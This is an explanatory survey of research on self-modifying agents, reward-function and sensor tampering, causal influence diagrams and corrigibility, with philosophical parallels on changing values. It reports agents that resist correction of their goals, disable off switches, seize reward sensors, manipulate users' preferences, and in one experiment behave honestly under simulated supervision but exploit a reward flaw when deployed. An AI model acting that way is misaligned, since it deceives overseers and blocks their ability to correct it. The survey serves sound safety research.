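Hibbard formalized the argument as Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*, which states that an agent that chooses its own next policy will always keep its current one. He assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor overwrite the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better. He defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain.

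Hibbard's result depends heavily on that assumption. The ignorant chess agent faces a tie, 6 against 6, so under Hibbard's tie-breaking rule it would never send the command either. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result also holds for ignorant agents, so it can't distinguish an agent that understands the danger from one that avoids it by convention. Theorem 16 shows that the realistic agent's modifications are harmless however it breaks ties.

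### Where the guarantee stops

Theorem 16 protects the agent's utility function but not the percepts it evaluates. In the chess example, the initial utility function is the reward in the latest percept. A realistic agent with that function would refuse to change it to "return 1", but would have good reason to hack the chess program so that it sends a reward of 1 for each game. The agent's unchanged utility function values the hack at 10 and honest play at 6. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, writing that their result "says nothing about" an agent that makes the chess program send reward when the agent isn't winning.

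The Gödel machine has the same weakness. Its standard utility function adds up reward inputs, and Schmidhuber notes that in some "uninteresting environments" the machine maximises reward by becoming dumb. If the best course is to repeat one pleasurable action for ever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. Every step counts as an improvement under its present utility function. Omohundro expected systems to protect their measurement of utility from corruption as well as the utility function, but that stronger claim does not follow from the theorems. Whether it holds depends on whether the agent's goal concerns the reward signal or the world.

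The guarantee also needs an agent that always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose initial choice may fall short of the best by a small amount ε. They prove that after t − 1 steps of self-modification, the expected loss from then on can be as large as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

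and that the worst case comes close to this bound. The loss grows because of discounting. From the agent's starting point, a loss that begins at step t shrinks by a factor of γ^(t−1), so an agent that is careless about small losses today can be careless about huge ones in the distant future. It may pick a successor that plays well for a while and then falls apart.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.1 after 22 games and about 1 after 44. After 61 games it exceeds 6, the entire value of honest play. Yet by the discounted standard the agent had at the start, the whole decline is a loss of at most 0.01. Someone who shared the agent's utility function but lived through the later games would consider the same changes a disaster.

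Other imperfections do less harm. Tětek and colleagues find that if the agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, inaccurate beliefs or the wrong discount factor, the possible loss does not grow over time. For example, an error of up to 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whether measured from the first game or the thousandth. They stress that their results are worst cases and that not every imperfect agent will do so badly.

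Theorem 16 assumes modification-independence, which means that the environment never reacts to the agent's goals directly. This rules out another kind of case. Suppose a blackmailer would threaten the agent because giving in would be the agent's best response. If the agent visibly changes its utility function so that giving in becomes worse than the threatened harm, the blackmailer has no reason to make the threat. Replacing its original goal may then be the agent's best way to achieve that goal.

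Even where the theorem applies, its consequences can be undesirable, because a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to construct goals that lead an agent to accept such corrections. Everitt and colleagues add that if designers make a realistic agent explore by trying actions that lower its expected utility, it may modify itself to stop exploring. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, treats the theorems and their successors as conditional results. It notes that a constraint verified for one version of a system may fail after the system revises itself.

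### Whose verdict counts after the change

Suppose the chess agent has sent the command after all. Its prospects have fallen from 6 to 1 by its old standard but are 10 by its new one, so the modified agent will rate itself a success. The realistic agent's refusal could therefore look like mere prejudice in favour of whichever goal came first.

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for people. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) starts from his own long indecision about whether to adopt a child. He currently values time with friends, but he has watched other people become parents and come to value time with their children more. Under the usual theory of rational choice, people should act on their beliefs and values, but the theory doesn't specify which values to use if the choice will change them. Pettigrew came to the problem through Edna Ullmann-Margalit's paper "Big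 Decisions", Krister Bykvist's "Prudence for Changing Selves" and L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience*.

One of Pettigrew's cases closely resembles the "return 1" command. Aneri has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. Conservation suits her present values, and police work would frustrate her now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more, and that police work would suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

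Suppose conservation scores 7 by her present values, while police work scores 3 by her present values and 7.2 by the values she would acquire. She chooses conservation if she judges by her present values, as a realistic agent would. If she instead judges each career by the values she would have while pursuing it, as a hedonistic agent would, she joins the police, and neither choice is obviously absurd.

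Other cases count against relying on future approval. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid this risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will probably love that child too much to swap them for any other. She would later be glad she hadn't waited, but this seems a poor reason not to wait. Cheragh is wondering whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. She will later disapprove of either choice, so future approval can't guide her.

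The present standard has awkward cases too. Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, for an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but will probably not enjoy it at ninety, so it seems foolish to pay for it. A defender of the present standard can answer that Erik presumably cares now about enjoying himself later. But then his later tastes count only because he cares about them now, and someone who didn't care about his own old age would, by this standard, have no reason to turn the offer down.

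Present values can also give someone a reason to change them. Giang values seriousness in everything and regards joking with friends as a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He could achieve this by spending time with a friend who strikes a better balance. Wishes like Giang's are a common reason people want to change, but the theorems exclude them by assuming modification-independence, which prevents the formal agents' utility functions from referring to changes in those functions.

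Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* presents this as something like a duty. Future selves deserve to have their values considered because present decisions affect them, and past selves may too if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. The person may still give their present values somewhat more weight. LSE's *Dementia, decision making and changing selves* traces the approach partly to the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of persons.

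In Aneri's case, if her present and future selves get equal weight, police work scores (3 + 7.2) / 2 = 5.1 and conservation scores 7. Police work scores higher only if the future self gets more than about 95 per cent of the weight.

The same method gives a stranger result for the chess agent. If the modified self gets weight v, the command is worth 1.5(1 − v) + 10v, which exceeds 6 once v is above about 53 per cent. But this result depends on treating the 10 as a meaningful measure of value. If the command installed "return 0" instead, the modified agent would behave the same way, since it would still be indifferent between all moves. Yet it would contribute 0 to the average, and no weight could make the change worthwhile. In ordinary decision theory, "return 1" and "return 0" express the same preferences, because adding a constant to a utility function does not change its rankings.

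The hedonistic agent sees a difference of 10 between these two commands, while the realistic agent values both at 1.5. The hedonistic calculation therefore works only if scores from different utility functions are comparable. Pettigrew spends a chapter on whether we can compare utilities between different selves, and considers several ways of putting them on a common scale. One is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, but this fails for "return 1", which has no worst or best outcome.

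The modified agent's claim to success is weak for the same reason. "Return 1" gives winning, losing and restoring the old utility function the same score of 10, so it can't show that sending the command was better than refusing.

Judging by the future goal is more meaningful if that goal ranks outcomes. For example, a command might make the agent score 1 for every game it fails to win. The modified agent would lose on purpose, which is easy, and would strictly prefer its new prospects, worth 10, to those of an honest player. Its old self would strictly prefer the honest player's prospects. Neither preference rests on a mistake that could be shown by appeal to the other goal. Settling the disagreement requires a further standard, such as the designers' intentions or a duty to one's other selves.

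A similar dispute arises when an AI system changes the preferences of the people it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models such cases by letting each action affect both the world's state and the person's next reward function. It argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence in these settings.

What the agent will do is an easier question, because it chooses by the standard it has at the time. A later standard affects the choice only if the present standard is to judge the future by the later one, as the hedonistic agent's is. This doesn't make the present standard wise or good, and it protects whatever goal the agent has. Suppose a fault gives a realistic chess agent the goal of not winning, and the agent can then restore its old utility function. If it keeps the new goal, it expects 10. If it restores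 the old one, it expects 1 for the current game and 0.9 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.6 for later games, because its old self fails to win 40 per cent of the time. That totals 4.6, so the agent keeps the faulty goal.

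## How agents that judge by their present reward function treat changes to it

A chess agent that judges the future by its present goal refuses the "return 1" command, but it also refuses to repair a goal that a fault has corrupted. This second refusal is awkward for designers, who rarely get a reward function right the first time and expect to revise it. Everitt and colleagues study the problem in a setting closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward function is a program in the agent's environment. Both the agent and a user who wants to correct the program can access it. The researchers draw the situation as a causal influence diagram to work out which changes the agent has reason to cause or prevent.

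### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares are decision nodes, where the agent chooses something. Diamonds are utility nodes, the quantities whose expected sum the agent tries to maximise. Circles are chance nodes, which cover everything else, such as the position of the pieces on a board. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node it comes from can causally affect the node it points to. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when choosing.

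*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that chooses which posts to show someone and gets its utility from clicks. The choice of posts affects the clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. It also affects the person's opinions, which affect the clicks. The designers want the system to match posts to the person's interests, but not to make the person more emotional so that their clicks become easier to predict.

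Influencing something can be an instrumental goal, meaning a means to utility, only if that thing lies on a directed path from a decision node to a utility node. Otherwise, the agent either can't change it or gains no utility from doing so. The system can't influence the person's original opinions, because they existed before it chose any posts. But influencing their later opinions can be an instrumental goal, because those opinions lie on the path from the posts to the clicks.

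The designers can remove that path by training a separate model to predict what the original person would click on and using its predictions as the system's utility. Changing the person's opinions then no longer raises the score. This works only if the model predicts the original person's clicks without including the effect of earlier posts.

The rule can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow from opinions to clicks means only that clicks may depend on opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for diagrams with a single decision, no rule based on arrows alone can rule out more incentives, because wherever the path exists, some choice of probabilities and utilities produces the incentive. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and it is only as reliable as the designers' knowledge of what causes what.

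Most agents make many decisions, but *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that existing work on incentives covers only one agent making one decision, and leaves extending it to future work. One workaround is to assume a policy for all later decisions and treat them as part of the environment. *MONA* (2025) uses the path rule to analyse a training method in which the agent maximises only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. It proves that such an agent has a control incentive over the state its current action produces but not over later states, while an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over all these states.

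The utility nodes in the diagram don't have to correspond to anything inside the machine. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", most obviously for a system that has finished training and no longer receives any reward. The diagram is useful for predicting such a system's behaviour only if the system still acts as though it were maximising its training reward.

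### Two routes to a higher reward

In the model of a modifiable reward function, S_t is the state of the world at step t, and Θ_t stands for the reward function installed at that step. The observed reward is R(S_t; Θ_t), the score that the installed function gives to the current state. The agent's first action, A_1, can affect both the next state and the next reward function, so the diagram contains two routes to the next reward:

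A_1 → S_2 → R_2

A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2

The route through S_2 is the one the designers had in mind, where the agent moves diamonds into the goal area. The route through Θ_2 is reward-function tampering. A standard agent that chooses at step k maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over t = k+1, …, m

where m is the last step. Both routes raise this sum, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper. It has none if the function already gives every state the maximum.

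Everitt and colleagues call their remedy current-RF optimisation, with RF short for reward function. The agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over t = k+1, …, m

Only one subscript has changed, so that every future state is now scored by Θ_k, the reward function in place when the agent chooses. The agent's utility would still be higher if Θ_k gave higher rewards, but Θ_k is already fixed when the agent acts, so its actions can't affect it. The later functions Θ_{k+1}, Θ_{k+2} and so on no longer enter the utility, so rewriting them doesn't directly raise the score.

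The agent needs to be able to evaluate the reward function on imagined states. Everitt and colleagues call this query access. It should often be feasible, since the function is usually a computer program, but the program has to accept the agent's own representation of the world as input.

A learned prediction of the reward looks similar to the present reward function but is a poor substitute for it. Suppose an agent plans with a model that it has trained on the rewards it received. If the agent accidentally steps a few times on the squares that change the reward function, a good model will learn that stepping on them leads to high reward, and the agent will plan to go back. The present reward function, by contrast, would not generally give a state a high score merely because someone had rewritten the function.

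Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea in a small grid based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the player can change the rules by pushing words around. At the start, the words reward collecting diamonds, which is what the user wants, but the grid contains more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to push the reward word so that rocks were rewarded, and then collected rocks. The current-RF agent used one value estimate for diamonds and another for rocks, and followed whichever one the current words selected. It left the words alone and collected diamonds. The standard agent received more observed reward but did much worse at the user's task. The experiment confirms the reasoning in a world where the agent can easily read its own reward function, which is the condition most likely to be missing elsewhere.

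### Two forecasts of the later self

Changing the subscript still leaves a problem, because the agent will choose again at the next step and may have a different reward function by then. If the function rewards both rocks and diamonds now but only diamonds later, the agent may spend its early steps bringing rocks to the goal area and its later steps removing them. This conflict between what an agent now wants its later self to do and what that later self will want to do is called time-inconsistency.

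An agent that considers time-inconsistency makes the same forecast as the realistic agent of the self-modification theorems: each later action will serve whatever reward function is then in place. It plans backwards, starting from the last decision, where no later self can interfere, and working towards the present. Its diagram contains the path

A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3

where R_3 is the score that the present function, Θ_1, gives to the later state. The next reward function therefore matters to the agent after all, because it determines what the agent will do next. Keeping Θ_2 the same as Θ_1 is a way to keep its later self on the job.

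An agent that ignores time-inconsistency makes the same forecast as the ignorant agent: it expects its later actions to keep serving its present reward function. This forecast omits the arrow from Θ_2 to A_2, so no path through the next reward function leads to utility. The agent therefore has no reason to cause or prevent a change to its reward function.

Suppose an agent's present reward function gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond, and 20 steps remain. The direct route to the rocks crosses the square where the user stands, and stepping on that square reverses both signs. A detour around the user takes 4 more steps.

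- If nothing changed the function, the direct route would put two rocks in the goal area after 6 steps, for a score of 14 × 2 = 28.
- The detour puts them there after 10 steps, for a score of 10 × 2 = 20.
- If the agent takes the direct route and the signs reverse, its later self brings in the only diamond instead. Assuming that this also takes 6 steps, the present function scores the result at 14 × (−1) = −14.

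The agent that considers the change expects to score 20 by taking the detour and −14 by crossing the user's square, so it takes the detour. If the user blocked every detour, it would stand still for all 20 steps and score 0 rather than cross. The agent that ignores the change expects 28 from crossing, so it crosses. It then gathers the diamond, and its forecast of 28 is badly wrong.

### Rocks, diamonds and an unwelcome correction

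These figures are based on the rocks-and-diamonds grid from Everitt and colleagues. In that grid, both signs start out wrong, the user's square corrects them, and two other squares each reverse one sign. Suppose, as before, that one diamond and two rocks are within reach. The table gives the reward per step once each agent has finished arranging them.

| Agent | Final signs | In the goal area | Observed reward | By the starting rule | By the intended rule |
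|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | diamond +1, rock +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Current-RF agent that considers changes | diamond −1, rock +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Current-RF agent that ignores changes | diamond +1, rock −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The standard agent collects everything, as before. The agent that considers changes avoids the user and both sign-reversing squares, and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores changes heads for the rocks, accepts the correction when its route crosses the user's square, and then gathers the diamond.

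The designers get their worst result, −2, from the agent that never touches a reward parameter. This depends on the reward function being wrong at the start. If the signs had been right, the agent that considers changes would have protected them and gathered only the diamond, while the standard agent would still have rewritten the rock sign.

By the starting rule, an agent that considers changes would lose 1 point of reward per step from the standard agent's unauthorised rewrite and 3 from the user's authorised correction. Its formula has no term for who made a change or why, so it treats changes made by the user, a burglar or a hardware fault alike.

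An agent that judges tampering to be a failure may still resist correction. Because it judges changes by its present reward function, it has a reason to leave that function alone and also a reason to stop others from improving it. Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates as a form of reward tampering, so avoiding the user may qualify, at least if the designers had assumed that the user could reach the agent.

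The same dilemma arises when the standard that changes is a person's tastes. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a recommender system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100 by his original tastes and +100 each time by his new ones. If the system scores each moment by his tastes at that moment and looks more than two steps ahead, it does best by converting him.

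A system that sticks to Bob's initial tastes doesn't try to change them. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his tastes, it keeps feeding him conspiracy theories. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". It also describes a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging them. The paper compares eight objectives for such cases and finds that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

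### What the indifference depends on

Three assumptions are needed to conclude that an agent which ignores time-inconsistency has no incentive to influence its future reward function. Each assumption removes a set of arrows from the diagram.

The reward function has to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if others can read the function. For example, an agent negotiating with programs that can inspect its code might get a better deal by installing a reward function that punishes broken promises. The deal would lead to states that its present function scores highly, so even an agent that ignores time-inconsistency would have a reason to make the change.

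The reward function also has to be uninformative about how the world will develop. If a user who wants diamonds also carries diamonds to the goal area herself, her correction would help the agent predict where the diamonds will be next and plan accordingly. The agent might then seek her out or press her for an early answer to get this information.

Finally, rewards have to be state-based. The present function may score anything in the world, such as rocks and diamonds, except which reward function is installed. A well-meaning designer could break this assumption by deducting a point whenever the function changes. The agent would then lose a point for every correction, whatever it predicted about its later behaviour. *Corrigibility Transformation* imposes a similar condition on the goals it covers, which it calls "basic" goals.

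These conditions are hard to meet for a system that works among people. Operators often inspect a system's reward function and treat the system differently because of what they find, and that alone means the function is not fully private.

### Objections to ignoring the future

An agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no reason to resist correction, but it also has no reason to help with it. It will walk across the sign-reversing squares if they lie on its shortest route, even though this could reverse its later behaviour. If the link through which the user sends corrections breaks, the agent has no motive to repair it. And because it is indifferent to changes in its reward function, a trivial bribe is enough to make it accept a new one.

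Irreversible actions are a more serious problem. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process. The user is about to change the agent's reward function so that it no longer rewards diamonds. The agent starts the process anyway, because its present function rewards diamonds and it gives no weight to the future one. It doesn't resist the correction, but the correction comes too late to stop the process.

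Existing learning algorithms show both kinds of behaviour. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen actions may differ from the actions that are carried out, for instance because a supervisor steps in. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so it learns as if no one will ever interfere. Evolution strategies try whole policies and favour those that collect the most reward, so they take any interference into account.

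Researchers tested four algorithms in two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves erratic. Q-learning and one variant of the Sarsa algorithm left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Evolution strategies and another Sarsa variant disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. None of the four behaved well in both grids, because an agent that ignores interference has no reason to disable its off switch but also no reason to avoid damage to itself.

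An agent that takes interference into account can also learn to deceive. In a third test, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In the real task, honest work earned a reward of 2 and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 3. Before allowing a real attempt, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the attempt, with a penalty of 3. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which worked honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. The agent trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both and kept getting caught.

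In 10 per cent of attempts, the test sent the agent to the option it hadn't chosen. The deceptive policy was therefore worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 per attempt, and Q-learning's policy 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may still be preferable here, because its failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument for ignorance during development, when the designers still expect to find mistakes. It is weaker for an agent working alone, because nobody is watching for failures and the damage it does to itself may go unrepaired.

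### Accepting some changes and resisting others

Everitt and colleagues point out that designers can build an agent that takes some future changes to itself into account when planning and ignores others. Ideally, it would plan without regard to the user's future corrections but guard against accidents and attackers. For this it needs a way to recognise which changes come from the user, and an attacker who can imitate the user will get past that check.

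Langlois and Everitt found a partial version of this in the whisky grid. If the designers record the action the agent chose, before drunkenness changes it, Q-learning treats the erratic moves as part of the environment and should learn to avoid the bottle. It can still ignore the off switch. But the designers have to sort the changes into the two groups beforehand, and the method doesn't work for a supervisor who reacts to the agent's whole policy, as in the simulation test.

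The reward function could also penalize walking over the sign-reversing squares, which would make an agent that ignores time-inconsistency avoid them. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether anyone can write such penalties reliably for a complicated environment.

*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a small grid to show how attempts to make an agent accept shutdown can go wrong. The agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. By default, the agent heads for the target and refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusals, it first goes to press the button. If they reward it for accepting, it tries to trigger requests that would not otherwise have occurred.

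The paper's alternative first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so a detour to the button would only waste time. It then replaces the agent's goal with a new one. For each action, the agent immediately receives a reward equal to the value the action would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused all updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent considers only this immediate reward, not later ones.

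Suppose that under the original goal the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown and 5 if it accepts, while the detour to the button is worth 8. With a bonus of 0.1, the new goal gives 10.1 for taking the direct route and accepting, 10 for taking it and refusing, and 8.1 for making the detour and accepting. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and stops if asked. The paper proves that, for basic goals and provided that two agents taking the same action get the same results, the new goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before the first update request.

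The agent still calculates how much refusing an update would serve its original goal, but it no longer gets more for actually refusing. However, the incentive to block updates disappears only where blocking them puts the agent at some disadvantage. If the button lay directly on the route to the target, pressing it would take no extra time, and the new goal would give the agent no reason to avoid it. The paper therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel puts the agent at a disadvantage, even a slight one.

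## Whether the goal is about signals or about the world

An agent that judges every future by its current goal may refuse to change that goal but still count taking control of the reward sensor as a success. This depends on whether the goal is about its observations, the state of the world, or its beliefs about the world.

### One sensor and three goals

Suppose the chess agent learns each game's result only from its sensor, and wins 60 per cent of its games when it plays honestly. If it seizes the sensor and holds it at 1, it wins only 50 per cent, because holding the sensor takes up some of its attention. It may also be able to erase its memory of the seizure. With these illustrative figures, three fixed goals give the following average scores per game.

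| What the goal scores | Honest play | Seizes the sensor and remembers | Seizes the sensor and forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reading | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the agent won | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent's later confidence that it won | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |

Seizing the sensor succeeds for an agent that cares about the reading but fails for one that cares about winning, even though that agent will never see a 0 again. The agent that cares about winning would be indifferent to the seizure if it played just as well afterward.

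The agent that cares about its later confidence gains only if it forgets the seizure. While it remembers, it knows that a reading of 1 carries no information, so after every game it is 50 per cent confident that it won. In general, if an agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and accounts for its own actions, its later confidence will on average equal its present estimate. It can plan to become better informed, but not more optimistic. To believe in wins that didn't happen, it has to damage its memory or its model of the world.

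Even an agent that cares about winning can judge whether it has won only from its history of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function of that history, and prove that an optimal policy exists. Such a function can give a reading of 1 a lower score if the history also shows the agent seizing the sensor. But someone still has to write a function that infers the state of the world from the history.

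### Computing utility on a model of the world

Hibbard proposed to do this in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history h. Out of all candidate programs q, it picks the one that maximises

P(h | q) × ρ(q)

where P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce this history, and ρ(q) is a prior weight that favours short programs. The program has internal states, which represent the parts of the world that the agent can't observe directly. In the second step, the agent computes its utility from those states:

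u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over z

Here z is one possible sequence of internal states, and u_q(h, z) is the utility if that sequence is the true one. In the chess example, z would include the real result of each game. After the agent seizes the sensor, a reading of 1 is no longer evidence of a win, so it adds nothing to u(h).

Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. He cares about his dogs' happiness, and when he can't see them, he infers from his mental model that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. A film on television deceives his senses, but he knows it is make-believe, so it doesn't change his model of the real world.

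In one of his examples, an agent would lose utility by deceiving itself. The environment contains a variable that is either true or false, and picks a new value for it at random every four steps. The agent can observe the variable, and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. It can also turn on a delusion box. If it keeps observing, it is certain of three guesses out of four and has a 50% chance of getting the other right, for an average utility of (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, every guess has a 50% chance of being right and the average falls to 0.5, so the agent leaves the box off.

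In a second example, the agent's utility depends on a variable that it never observes and has to infer from two others. Hibbard proves that this agent won't use the box either, because false observations would make its inferences worse.

These agents avoid delusion only because they need information, and they do not always need it. In the four-step example, the agent has to look only once after each random change and loses nothing by using the box for the other three steps. Hibbard notes that in a fully deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model needs no further observations. It would have no reason to prefer true observations to false ones, although its goal would still concern the world.

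The proposal also requires the designers to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which it matches to some structure in the model. The specification may match nothing or several things. Hibbard expects this to be manageable for agents built to act in the physical world, since designers know roughly what that world contains. He lists chess among the environments that designers can program in completely, but they can do this only for the board, not for a room with a sensor, a referee and operators in it.

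Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the model has to be accurate. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He also credits his own world model with keeping him off methamphetamine, since it predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife. But that prediction keeps him off the drug only because he judges the change in his motives by his present ones. A person with an equally good model who cared only about pleasure might well take the drug.

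### A picture taped to the lens

Everitt and colleagues study the same problem in a version of their rocks and diamonds environment where the agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it. Its reward depends on the number of diamonds in its most recent view of the goal area. Stepping on one special square adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

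The agent gets the highest observed reward by covering its whole view with four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. Pushing a real diamond there would earn less.

To model this, Everitt and colleagues write each observation as O(S_t; Θ^O_t), where Θ^O_t describes how the state S_t appears to the camera. The agent can raise its reward through the path

A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2

without moving a diamond. Their Claim 6 is that a standard agent may have a reason to do so.

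The remedy for reward-function tampering was to score future states with the present reward function. The equivalent here would be to score future states by what the present, untaped camera would show. This is harder because the agent can run a reward function, which is a program, on any input, while a camera's input is the world itself.

The agent has less incentive to tamper with the reward function's input if they share a camera, because taping over the lens would also block the agent's own view. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can falsify that camera's input and still see clearly. Giving the reward function a separate camera therefore makes input tampering more attractive, even though it might look like a precaution.

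### Rewards based on histories and on beliefs

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. According to Claim 7, some history-based reward function avoids input tampering if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The proof is that the history shows whether the agent has followed that policy so far, so the function can reward the agent only while it has. In the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, then one step to the right, and then stops.

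A designer who could write this function could program the policy directly instead, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A useful reward function would detect a completed task however the agent had done it, and Claim 7 doesn't show how to build one. A history-based function also doesn't prevent the agent from rewriting it, since it can't penalise the agent once another function has replaced it.

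The other remedy develops Hibbard's idea. An agent that plans ahead needs a predictive model. This model summarises the agent's history in a belief state, such as a list of probabilities for possible states of the world. The reward function scores this belief state instead of the raw observation, so a taped-on diamond doesn't raise the reward as long as the agent's beliefs still represent where the real diamond is.

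But a different predictive model may encode the same beliefs differently. Suppose the chess agent stores its beliefs as two numbers, the probability of a win followed by the probability of a loss, and the reward function reads the first. After a likely win, the belief state is (0.9, 0.1) and the reward is 0.9. If an update to the model reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the reward is 0.1. The agent would now do better by losing, because the reward function still reads the first number, which has become the probability of a loss.

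How the agent treats such an update depends on what it predicts about its later self, as it did for changes to the reward function. Claims 8 and 9 assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private in the sense already defined for reward functions.

- Claim 8 covers an agent that takes into account how a new model would change its later choices. It may have a reason to preserve its present model. This protects the goal from accidents, but it could also lead the agent to resist training that would make its predictions more accurate. Alternatively, the agent could accept the new model and adjust the reward function to fit.
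- Claim 9 covers an agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its later choices. It has no reason to influence future models, so it neither tampers with them nor protects them.

### When the reward function misreads the beliefs

Claim 9 leaves a gap, because the reward function has to interpret the agent's belief state correctly. If it doesn't, the agent may get reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Suppose a chess agent's beliefs consist of thousands of numbers, and the function treats one of them as the probability of a win. This may work in every ordinary game, but if that number also rises when the opponent's clock breaks, the agent has a reason to break clocks. The error is then in how the function interprets the agent's beliefs, and the agent isn't deceiving itself, since it knows that it hasn't won.

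Everitt and colleagues argue that the problem is solvable in principle. If an agent doesn't tamper with its predictive model, its belief states keep a stable relation to states of the world, so designers have something fixed to interpret. This makes a correct interpretation possible, but designers can't tell from the stability alone whether theirs is correct.

The beliefs also have to contain the relevant facts. Training a model to predict observations rewards it for representing something only if that thing could affect a future observation. In the grid, the agent can always clear its lens, so representing the real diamond's position still helps prediction. But if nothing the chess agent with a stuck sensor will ever observe depends on who won, its model could stop distinguishing wins from losses without predicting any worse. A partial solution is to reward the agent only when its history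 makes it clear that the task is complete, which gives it an incentive to keep the evidence available.

### When the model of the world changes

A goal defined in terms of an agent's model of the world must still make sense when the model improves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, whose basic objects may not include atoms, so its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is the set of things that exist according to its model.

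A goal about observations, such as AIXI's, avoids the crisis because the possible readings of a sensor stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. De Blanc still finds such goals unsatisfactory, because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that designers want, and the agent may manipulate it. Defining a goal on the signal therefore makes tampering attractive. Designers can define the goal on the world instead, but then it depends on a theory that may turn out to be wrong.

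De Blanc proposes translating the goal into the new model. Let U be a utility function on the old model's states, and let φ map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent scores a new state by the expected value of U under that distribution. De Blanc chooses φ, along with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible.

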